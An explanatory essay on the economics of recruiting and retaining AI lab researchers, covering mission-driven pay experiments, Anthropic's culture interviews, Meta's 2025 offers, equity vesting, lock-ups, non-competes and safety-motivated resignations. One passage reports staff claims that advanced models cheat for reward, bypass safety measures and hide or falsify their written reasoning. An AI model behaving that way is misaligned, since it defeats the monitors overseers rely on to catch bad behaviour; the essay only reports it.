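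A researcher could partly test whether public credit improves engineers' outside offers by comparing the careers of the serving engineers named in OpenAI's GPT-4 list with those of similar OpenAI engineers whose projects had no such list. If the named engineers began moving to rivals faster after March 2023, when the report came out, the credit probably improved their offers. The test would be only partial because public profiles would show those moves, but not the pay rises that OpenAI gave to people who stayed.

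## Mission as a reason to join, stay or leave

Papers, open models and named credit help a researcher's own career, but a mission can matter even to someone who gets no credit. In experiments with ordinary jobs, more people applied and applicants asked for less pay when employers mentioned a social purpose. Anthropic tries to hire people who believe in its mission, and some of its staff turned down large offers from Meta in 2025. Their shares were also becoming much more valuable, so it is hard to tell how much the mission influenced their decision to stay. People who risked or gave up money to leave a lab on principle provide clearer evidence, but there are few of them.

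### Experiments on employers' purpose

Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry company and hired real workers for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They randomly varied whether they offered job seekers $11 or $15 an hour and whether they presented the work as serving a social purpose. Mentioning the purpose raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% higher wage would. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

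Applying for a job takes little effort, so extra applications don't show how much pay anyone would give up. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured pay demands directly in two experiments with online workers who didn't know they were in a study. In the first, 434 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents among those who hadn't. Chance could explain this 11% difference.

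The message had a much clearer effect on workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but most of that gap disappeared when they received the message. Sauermann and Roach similarly found that more able scientists placed a higher value on publishing.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers on another website, Elance, bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131. This difference of $58, or 44%, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $16 to $100. It also depends partly on a few very high bids from people who hadn't seen the message. When Burbano dropped the most extreme bids and adjusted for gender and experience, the difference shrank to about $30. The message also mentioned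 excellent service to customers, which may have affected the bids.

Workers may prefer a responsible employer for selfish reasons. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers who thought the charitable giving showed that the employer treated its workers well asked for 2.8 cents less than those who didn't, after allowing for their other answers. Those who said the giving made them feel good asked for 1.1 cents less, a difference that could easily be chance. A candidate might expect a lab that talks about safety to keep its promises to staff, and so accept less pay without caring much about the dangers of AI.

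A social purpose can also make staff behave worse. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced a social responsibility programme. Their other tests pointed to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to misbehave elsewhere. Poorer work could therefore offset some of what an employer saves on wages.

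### Wages at greener employers

All of these jobs were short, but Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied ordinary careers, using records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable various sectors were, 95 in all. Their main analysis compared the wages of men with similar abilities in the same occupation and year. It covers men because military enlistment tests had measured their abilities.

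In the July 2026 version of the study, men in the greenest fifth of sectors earned about 8% less than similar men elsewhere. The gap was about 5% for men who had worked in both kinds of sector, a comparison that resembles Stern's of offers to the same biologist but covers far more people. The men in greener sectors did not catch up through faster pay rises, even after ten years with an employer, and did not work shorter hours. Companies with the best environmental ratings also paid about 4% less than others in the same industry.

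Krueger and colleagues conclude that workers accept lower pay for greener employers, though they acknowledge that no single test is decisive. Godøy and Isaksen's *A green wage premium?*, another study of official records, found that green companies nevertheless paid more than other companies would pay the same workers, apparently because successful, innovative companies shared some of their revenue with staff. But companies with high carbon emissions paid a premium roughly twice as large. A rich employer with an attractive purpose may therefore pay well, but less than it would need to without that purpose.

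Anthropic could be such an employer. If the Swedish range of 5% to 10% applied to a $1 million package, the mission would be worth $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That could be enough to make someone choose Anthropic over a similar offer, but it would not make up for one several times larger. The value could be much higher for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, or zero for someone who thinks that idea is absurd.

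### Anthropic's culture interview and fixed pay

Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading labs since its founding, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. The company tells staff in its values statement that "the mission is what we're all here for".

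Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview and is willing to turn away technically strong people who do badly in it. By August 2026 interviewers were reportedly asking how candidates would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, was the first to report the question. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, quotes a candidate who admitted they "would not be happy if the stock went to 0" and said they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business.

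That candidate was honest, but others can learn what Anthropic wants to hear. Some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching before their interviews. Suppose 40% of candidates are committed to safety and 90% of them pass the culture interview. If half of the other candidates also pass, about 55% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the other candidates' pass rate to 80%, the committed share falls to 43%, only slightly above the 40% Anthropic would get without the interview.

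Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 were a harder test of commitment to the mission because they involved real money. On the Big Technology podcast that July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had told staff that the company would not match individual offers. Anthropic sets each employee's pay by level, and Amodei thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. He said that Anthropic had lost fewer people than other companies, and that some of his staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to the mission, and that this was impossible.

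A company with no mission might also have refused to match the offers. Suppose Meta offered one engineer an extra $10 million, and Anthropic had to give the same increase to everyone at that engineer's level to keep its pay fair. If 100 people were at that level, matching the one offer would cost $1 billion. Losing several good engineers could cost Anthropic less. The refusal is still evidence about the people who stayed, but only if they had better-paid offers and expected to earn less by staying.

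### Choosing committed people or persuading them

Anthropic also tries to strengthen its employees' commitment after it hires them. Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). He says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*).

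If Anthropic mainly selects people who already believe in the mission, its recruits should differ from OpenAI's on their first day. If its talks and memos change minds, the difference should grow the longer people stay. In Hedblom, Hickman and List's experiment, purpose affected who applied, but those workers did not spend years hearing a chief executive talk about the mission.

A survey of current staff could not show whether they were committed to the mission when they joined or were persuaded later, partly because some people leave. Suppose 60 of 100 recruits are committed to the mission, and 20 of the other 40 leave within a year. The committed share rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. To distinguish the two explanations, Anthropic would need to survey the same people when they joined and again later, and guarantee that managers would never see individual answers.

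The answer matters more as the company grows. A lab of 85 people could recruit mostly from the small community that already worried about AI risk, but a lab of more than 5,000 has to recruit far more widely. If its culture depends on selection, fast hiring will probably dilute it. Persuasion could keep pace with hiring for longer, although new recruits may learn to repeat the company's views without sharing them.

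### Valuable shares and a divided safety movement

Refusing Meta's money may have been a good investment. Suppose an engineer had $2 million of unvested Anthropic shares and could get $10 million at Meta. Staying would cost $8 million if the share price didn't change, but nothing if it rose fivefold. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at roughly 20 times that in November 2026. The share price rose less than that because the company issued new shares, but an engineer who expected such growth could have stayed for the money alone.

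According to Mills, Amodei was worried by August 2026 that people were coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons. Fore reports that he was concerned about keeping genuinely committed people when the shares promised so much wealth. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes true believers and effective altruists from staff who hoped to profit from the share listing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

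A person can care about both pay and mission. Amodei and his six co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. An employee who planned to do the same might choose the better-paid job because it would let them give more. Choosing the higher offer is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't care about doing good.

Some critics think a sincere mission makes matters worse. Nolan reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Campaigners such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants governments to halt development of more powerful AI, have argued that labs use the talent and reputation of safety-minded people to build the technology those people fear. The theory of mission-driven pay makes this objection more specific. If a researcher accepts $200,000 less to work at Anthropic and then spends the year making its models more capable, the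 forgone salary helps pay for faster progress in AI.

Anthropic's defenders reply that someone will build powerful AI anyway, and that careful people should be among the first to do it. The disagreement depends largely on what would happen if those people stayed away, so both sides can accept the same evidence about why people join. If another lab would have built an equally capable model a month later, their work advanced the technology by only a month and may have made it safer. But if Anthropic's models push its rivals to move faster, their work could have advanced it by much more.

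### Resignations from OpenAI

OpenAI has lost safety researchers who thought it had moved away from its mission. Jan Leike, who jointly led its work on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, which gained a senior scientist partly because of OpenAI's reputation. His complaint also shows how closely a lab's mission is tied to its budget, since he could judge how much OpenAI cared about safety by the computing power it gave his team.

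Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left the month before because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. His refusal is unusually strong evidence of principle, since he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. But he took that risk to stay free to criticise OpenAI after leaving, and he could have resigned and kept the shares by signing.

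Military work created another conflict in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning, so the letter shows that many employees shared the concern but not that they would leave over it.

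### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Anthropic's reputation for safety has also led some staff to leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. MPR News reported that his posts about the decision reached more than 100 million people overnight.

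Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully understood what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build such AI first. He wanted American labs to agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

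His career fits the critics' description. He had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to State of AI, and worked on making its models more capable. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. The mission that attracted him was also his reason for leaving within months, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He therefore probably gave up unvested shares, though he did not disclose the amount.

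Anthropic had also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that people who joined for a mission will object when their employer changes it. But Coxon did not mention the pledge in his posts, and he criticised OpenAI as well, so his case doesn't show that this change made him leave.

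Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the alignment science team. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger nonetheless called Coxon correct and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

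Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree mainly about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger. A survey that measured only how worried staff were about AI could therefore give both men the same score and fail to predict which of them would leave. It would also need to cover whether staff thought their own lab was making the outcome better.

### Academics who stayed away

Some people decide against joining a lab. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), written with Bharat Chandar, explains why Frazier stayed at the University of Texas and Chandar at Stanford. Both have seen friends and colleagues move to labs. They worry that the labs are concentrating knowledge of AI in a "Silicon Tower" and leaving society without the experts it needs to govern what the companies build.

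Frazier and Chandar's argument is compelling partly because they admit what they miss by staying outside the labs. People inside can use models months ahead of anything the public has, and the median researcher at OpenAI now gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar think outsiders' independence is worth that loss. Like Brundage's policy work, their research doesn't need a frontier lab's computing power, which makes it easier to stay outside.

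Refusals like theirs barely show up in data on staff movements. Someone who declines an offer and stays at a university doesn't change their public profile, and few people write an article about declining. Many people could therefore have refused to join Anthropic despite Zeki's high ratio of arrivals to departures there. The lab's own record of declined offers would help, but it would still leave out people who never applied.

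### Staff who doubt the strongest models

By November 2026 similar doubts had spread among people who still worked at the labs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

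The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to earn a high score, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers also rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

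The companies' staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Businesses and scientists might then benefit from them through specific products, without direct access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

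Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10,000 people at the two companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. The article also doesn't show how many of the doubters plan to leave. Some may stay because they think they can influence the decision from inside, as Hubinger apparently does, and others because their shares haven't vested.

If the labs kept their best models internal, researchers who want to use the most capable models would have even more reason to join, since they could not get access any other way. Engineers would lose the chance to point to a famous product, because the public would never see their best work. Among people who care about the mission, some might see the policy as restraint, while others, who share Frazier and Chandar's worry about concentrated power, might see it as a reason to leave.

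### Offers with equal expected pay

The cleanest test of whether a lab's mission attracts researchers would follow candidates who had offers from two labs for similar work and the same expected pay, with equity counted at the value each candidate expected. If the mission didn't matter and the jobs were otherwise alike, about half the candidates should choose each lab. A study would need roughly 200 candidates to reliably detect a 60/40 split.

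Comparing choices at different pay gaps would then put a dollar value on the preference. Suppose 60% choose Anthropic when the expected pay is equal, and only half do when the rival offers $150,000 more. The typical candidate would give up about $150,000 to work at Anthropic. That figure would include the value of colleagues, computing power and access to Claude, as well as the mission.

A sudden change of mission could help to separate its influence from that of other motives, because the work, pay and colleagues initially stay the same when a lab signs a military contract or drops a safety pledge. If the lab's job offer acceptance rate fell over the next few weeks, compared with rival labs, the change would probably be the reason. If staff had answered confidential questions about the mission beforehand, researchers could also check whether the most committed people were the most likely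 to leave, since those who joined for the money should carry on much as before.

Labs could also test the effect of mentioning their mission in recruiting messages, as Meta could with its open models. They would mention it in a random half of the messages and record who replies, who accepts an offer and who is still there two years later. The results would show whether mentioning the mission brings in people who stay or only produces more applications, as a sentence about social purpose did for a data-entry company.

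## Pay, computing power and contracts in the bidding for researchers

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each, but most of the OpenAI staff it approached turned it down or never got as far as an offer. Meta's rivals had fast-rising shares, bonuses for people who stayed and, at DeepMind in London, contracts that delayed a move to a competitor. Pay and contract terms like these probably explain much of why Anthropic and OpenAI have attracted and kept staff so well. It is harder to tell how much of the difference between the two companies they explain.

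### Meta's recruiting drive

Meta's Llama 4 model was poorly received in the spring of 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by recruiting a new research group from other labs. He kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted, according to Fortune (2025). He visited some of them at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to The Batch's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta also invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that the internal memo announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs listed 11 other recruits.

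The pay is not well documented, unlike the investment and the names. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Bosworth said that Meta had offered some people $100 million in total compensation, not as a signing bonus, according to The Batch's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. The largest would average $75 million a year, more than four times the $17.1 million median for S&P chief executives in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

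The two companies disagreed mainly about how many people got such offers and when the money would be paid. The timing matters to a recruit because a signing bonus is paid at the start, while most of a four-year package in shares depends on staying and on the share price. Both men also had reasons to distort the numbers. A huge figure made Meta look desperate and anyone who left OpenAI look greedy, while Bosworth was speaking to Meta employees who might have asked for the same.

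### Who accepted, refused and left

*Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. One of those hired, Shengjia Zhao, became the scientific leader of the new group. Altman told his staff that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and "had to go quite far down their list". Some of those who didn't join may have received only a message, and others got a better offer from OpenAI, so the figures don't show how many people gave up more money by staying.

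People familiar with the refusals told Jin and Hagey that the researchers thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence, wanted to work at a smaller company, and were wary of their work going into a product funded mainly by advertising. Meta hired even fewer people from Anthropic. The two whom Jin and Hagey name, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had both previously spent years at Meta, which may have made them easier to persuade.

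WIRED reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, and Axios found a year later that several of Meta's prized hires had quickly left, some for OpenAI. Researchers who return have tried both jobs, so their choice is better evidence than a refused offer that something other than Meta's pay mattered. But OpenAI may have raised their pay to get them back.

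The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Jin and Hagey put it at $1 billion, or as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares rose extraordinarily. Meta called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later. Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons, and the terms of his contract are not public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*.

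OpenAI had tried to hire Tulloch in 2016, when he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. It was then offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, so joining would have cut his pay by $500,000 a year, or more than 60%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. He joined seven years later, when ChatGPT was famous and OpenAI's valuation was rising fast. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a fifth of their salary to publish. Tulloch may well have been willing to take a cut of that size to work at OpenAI in 2016, but the cut he faced was about three times as large.

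### Computing power and small teams

Zuckerberg argued in July 2025 that people were overlooking other reasons to join Meta. He said recruits used to ask him how many people they would manage, but AI researchers wanted the fewest people reporting to them and "the most GPUs", the chips used to train models. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI* quotes him as calling computing power per researcher a strategic advantage in recruiting.

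Researchers test ideas by training models, so someone with more chips can try more ideas, or try them at closer to the scale of a real product. Suppose one lab reserves 100,000 chips for 2,000 researchers, or 50 each, and another reserves 50,000 for a team of 100, or 500 each. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 500 chips cost about $8.8 million a year, and 50 cost about $880,000. The difference is larger than all but the highest salaries, and researchers could not easily cover it with their own money.

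A small team also makes it easier for colleagues and rivals to see who did what. Computing power and a small team can therefore improve a researcher's reputation as well as the work.

Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in saying that people were not joining Meta just for money. A year later, though, top researchers told Axios that they cared deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. But labs rarely disclose how many chips each team receives, and a company's total is a poor guide to any one team's share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about $150 million per employee, but much of that computing power will go to answering customers' requests. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI showed that a team inside a rich lab can still struggle to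 get enough computing power.

A candidate could ask for a guaranteed number of chips in the contract. A lab could then vary the pay and chips it offers and compare acceptance rates to estimate how much money the chips are worth to candidates. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether researchers who choose the lab with the most chips are drawn by the chips, the colleagues or the model, since labs with more chips also tend to have better colleagues and models.

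### How shares attract and restrain staff

Shares attract recruits because they can become worth far more than their value on the day of the offer. The same rise makes it expensive to leave. Suppose an engineer receives $1 million in shares, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year for four years. The amount lost by leaving is:

shares forfeited = original grant × change in share price × fraction not yet vested

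| Share price after one year | Value of vested shares | Value forfeited by leaving then |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original price | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| Unchanged | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Four times the original price | $1 million | $3 million |

If the share price quadruples, the engineer would keep $1 million on leaving and forfeit $3 million. A rival that offered the same salary and a new $1 million grant would still be $2 million short. Meta's offers often included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares that recruits lost by leaving, according to The Batch.

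The restraint weakens with time. If the share price stays at its new level, the forfeited amount falls to $2 million after the second year, $1 million after the third and nothing after the fourth, unless the lab grants more shares. It also depends on when someone joined. Someone hired for the same job a year later, with a $1 million grant at the higher price, receives $250,000 of shares a year, while the earlier recruit receives $1 million. A rival could therefore hire the newer engineer for much less, even if both are equally good and equally happy.

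The decision depends on the price the engineer expects when the shares vest. Two engineers with identical contracts can therefore disagree about whether they can afford to leave. One who expects the price to halve has $1.5 million to lose, while one who expects it to double again has $6 million to lose.

### Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share and the size of the sale at 980 million shares. Existing holders sold about 23.6 million of these, or 2.4% of the total, for just under $2 billion. Anthropic had enlarged the offering by 155 million shares since its announcement of 10 November, all of them new shares sold by the company. The statement does not include the number of employees among the sellers.

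The Russian news site Life.ru, citing a Telegram channel, reports that most Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The rest become available later. Under those terms, an employee with 100,000 vested shares held about $9.7 million in stock at the first day's closing price of $97.17, but could sell only about $970,000 of it. Life.ru's report is a weak source for such an important contract term, but it fits The Information's August report, *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, that the company was considering unusually long restrictions.

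Unlike vesting, a lock-up (a temporary restriction on selling shares) gives employees little reason to stay, because those who resign normally keep their vested shares even if they can't sell them yet. But it delays when they have enough cash to retire, start a company or take a badly paid job they would prefer. It is therefore too early to answer Palazzolo's question about an exodus. If sellable wealth causes people to leave, departures should rise once staff can sell more shares after the 2026 results, with the largest rise among early recruits whose grants have largely vested.

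Keeping the shares is also risky. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that listed about six months before Anthropic, had fallen sharply by early November, hurting employees who had kept theirs. In August, The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic had also considered making ordinary employees sell through plans arranged in advance. People with such a plan don't have to guess the best moment to sell, and are less likely to be suspected of insider trading.

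The listing also changes what Anthropic can offer new recruits, because new grants have less room to multiply than earlier ones did. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the company's value at that price as $1.5 trillion. For a new grant to quadruple as in the example, the company would have to reach about $6 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

Anthropic's filing creates another class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on a few matters but no right to any money. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Staff who care about how Anthropic is run may value that vote even though they can't sell it.

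### Counter-offers and vesting at OpenAI

OpenAI employees have had to rely on share sales that the company arranges with investors. In October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By late October Parekh expected the listing in 2027. Employees who want to sell large holdings on the open market therefore still have a reason to wait, but waiting does not itself require them to stay in the job once their shares have vested.

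Reuters reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had offered some researchers who were interested in joining Safe Superintelligence $2 million to stay, plus $20 million or more in equity on top of what they had. Bosworth said that Altman countered Meta's offers when Meta began its recruiting drive. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that he felt as though someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that he and Altman were adjusting pay. In August The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions and spread over two years.

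These payments show that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was willing to bid for its own staff. They also make its retention figures harder to interpret, because a researcher who stays for a counter-offer counts the same as one who never considered leaving. Bonuses spread over two years can also delay some departures until the end of that period.

OpenAI has also made it easier for recruits to keep shares if they leave early. Many start-ups have a one-year "cliff", under which no shares vest until an employee's first anniversary, when a quarter vest at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

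With a one-year cliff, an employee with a $1 million grant who loses the job after 11 months receives no shares. If the grant vests monthly from the start, the employee keeps about $229,000 worth. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fear of dismissal before their first shares vested. But the change also lets a recruit who gets a better offer in the eighth month, and would once have waited for the anniversary, leave with some shares. It should help OpenAI hire, but could raise departures in the first year.

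Pay is high even for ordinary staff. OpenAI projected about $6 billion of stock pay for 2025, according to *OpenAI Scraps Vesting Cliff for New Hires to Retain AI Talent*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reporting. That is more than $1.3 million for each of the 4,500 people OpenAI employed in March 2026, and the 2025 average was probably higher because the company was smaller then.

### Non-competes in London and California

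Unlike its Californian rivals, DeepMind uses paid non-competes, which Business Insider first reported in April 2025. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that desperate researchers were contacting him every week to ask how to escape, and urged people not to sign such contracts. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

A year's salary covers only part of what a researcher loses by waiting. Suppose a rival promises a DeepMind researcher $1 million in shares, priced on the day the researcher starts. If the rival's shares quadruple during a 12-month wait, the $1 million buys a quarter as many. Had the researcher started at once, the shares would be worth $4 million. The researcher also misses a year of experience in a field where methods change within months, and becomes less useful to the rival, presumably as DeepMind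 intends.

California's law, which dates from 1872, voids almost any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise non-competes that employees signed elsewhere, although a British court need not accept that. English judges are also suspicious of non-competes, but they will enforce one if the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than is reasonable. Employers in Britain can also put staff on "garden leave", during which they remain employed and paid through their notice period but do no work. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but Parliament did not pass the change before the 2024 election.

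Californian companies can still sue over trade secrets. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing it for allegedly using internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Such a lawsuit can make a rival more careful about what it asks recruits, but it does not stop people from changing employer.

DeepMind could estimate how much non-competes matter by comparing its researchers in similar jobs in London and California. If non-competes prevent moves, Californian staff should leave for rivals more often. But they also live closer to those rivals, so the comparison would need to focus on how departure rates changed after DeepMind introduced or lengthened the restriction. Candidates who know about the restriction may also ask for more pay or decline to join, and departure rates would not measure either effect.

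### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Start-up founders have large shareholdings, a prestigious title and more control than almost any employee. More than 20 colleagues followed Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, when she started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors put in $2 billion within months. Jin and Hagey describe staff who had been loyal to Murati since their time at OpenAI, and a flat organisation where even senior researchers had the title "member of technical staff", like everyone else. When Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, but none had left by August.

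That loyalty lasted a few months for some of the founders. Tulloch left for Meta in October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng left that summer, the fourth co-founder to go within a year. She wanted to escape the position itself, so a larger shareholding might not have kept her.

Safe Superintelligence tried to make its staff hard to find. According to Jin and Hagey, its founder, Ilya Sutskever, mostly hired little-known people he could train, and the company discouraged them from naming it on LinkedIn. Waldman's theory of hidden staff supports this strategy. But the company could not hide its chief executive, Daniel Gross, who was already well known as an investor. In 2025, Sutskever refused Zuckerberg's offer to buy the company, and Meta hired Gross instead.

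Two start-ups are too few to show whether founders leave more often than employees. Reporters also write about founders who leave but rarely about those who stay, such as Anthropic's seven, who were all still there in August 2025. Safe Superintelligence's staff keep the company off their profiles, so firms like SignalFire and Zeki could not measure its retention.

### Cashing in before AI does more of the work

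Some researchers think they can command this pay for only a few more years. They told Axios they feared losing bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even clients with very large shareholdings often ask what would happen if their luck changed. The researchers' employers are trying to automate the work of building models. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is making AI that improves AI.

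If the fear is justified, money now is worth more relative to a better career later. In the earlier example, a researcher's papers brought an expected gain of $100,000, just enough to make up for lower pay. Suppose AI has a 30% chance each year of wiping out the premium for human researchers. The premium then has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of lasting three years, and the expected gain from publishing falls to about $34,000. A researcher who publishes to build a reputation is then better off taking the higher salary. The change takes nothing from someone who publishes out of a taste for science, and they might even hurry to do the work while people still can.

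The fear of being replaced by AI also affects which kind of pay researchers want. A researcher who might be redundant in two years should prefer cash or shares that vest immediately to shares that vest over four years. But shares in a leading lab are also insurance, because they should be worth most if AI replaces researchers. This could make Anthropic and OpenAI more attractive than Meta or Google, whose share prices also depend on their many other businesses.

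The window for high pay may not close as these researchers expect. If one person can direct hundreds of AI agents, a lab might pay its best people more than ever and employ fewer others. The belief that the window will close could still influence where people work now. A lab could measure this belief by asking candidates how long they expect their skills to remain scarce. Those who expect the shortest time should be the most willing to trade future shares for cash.

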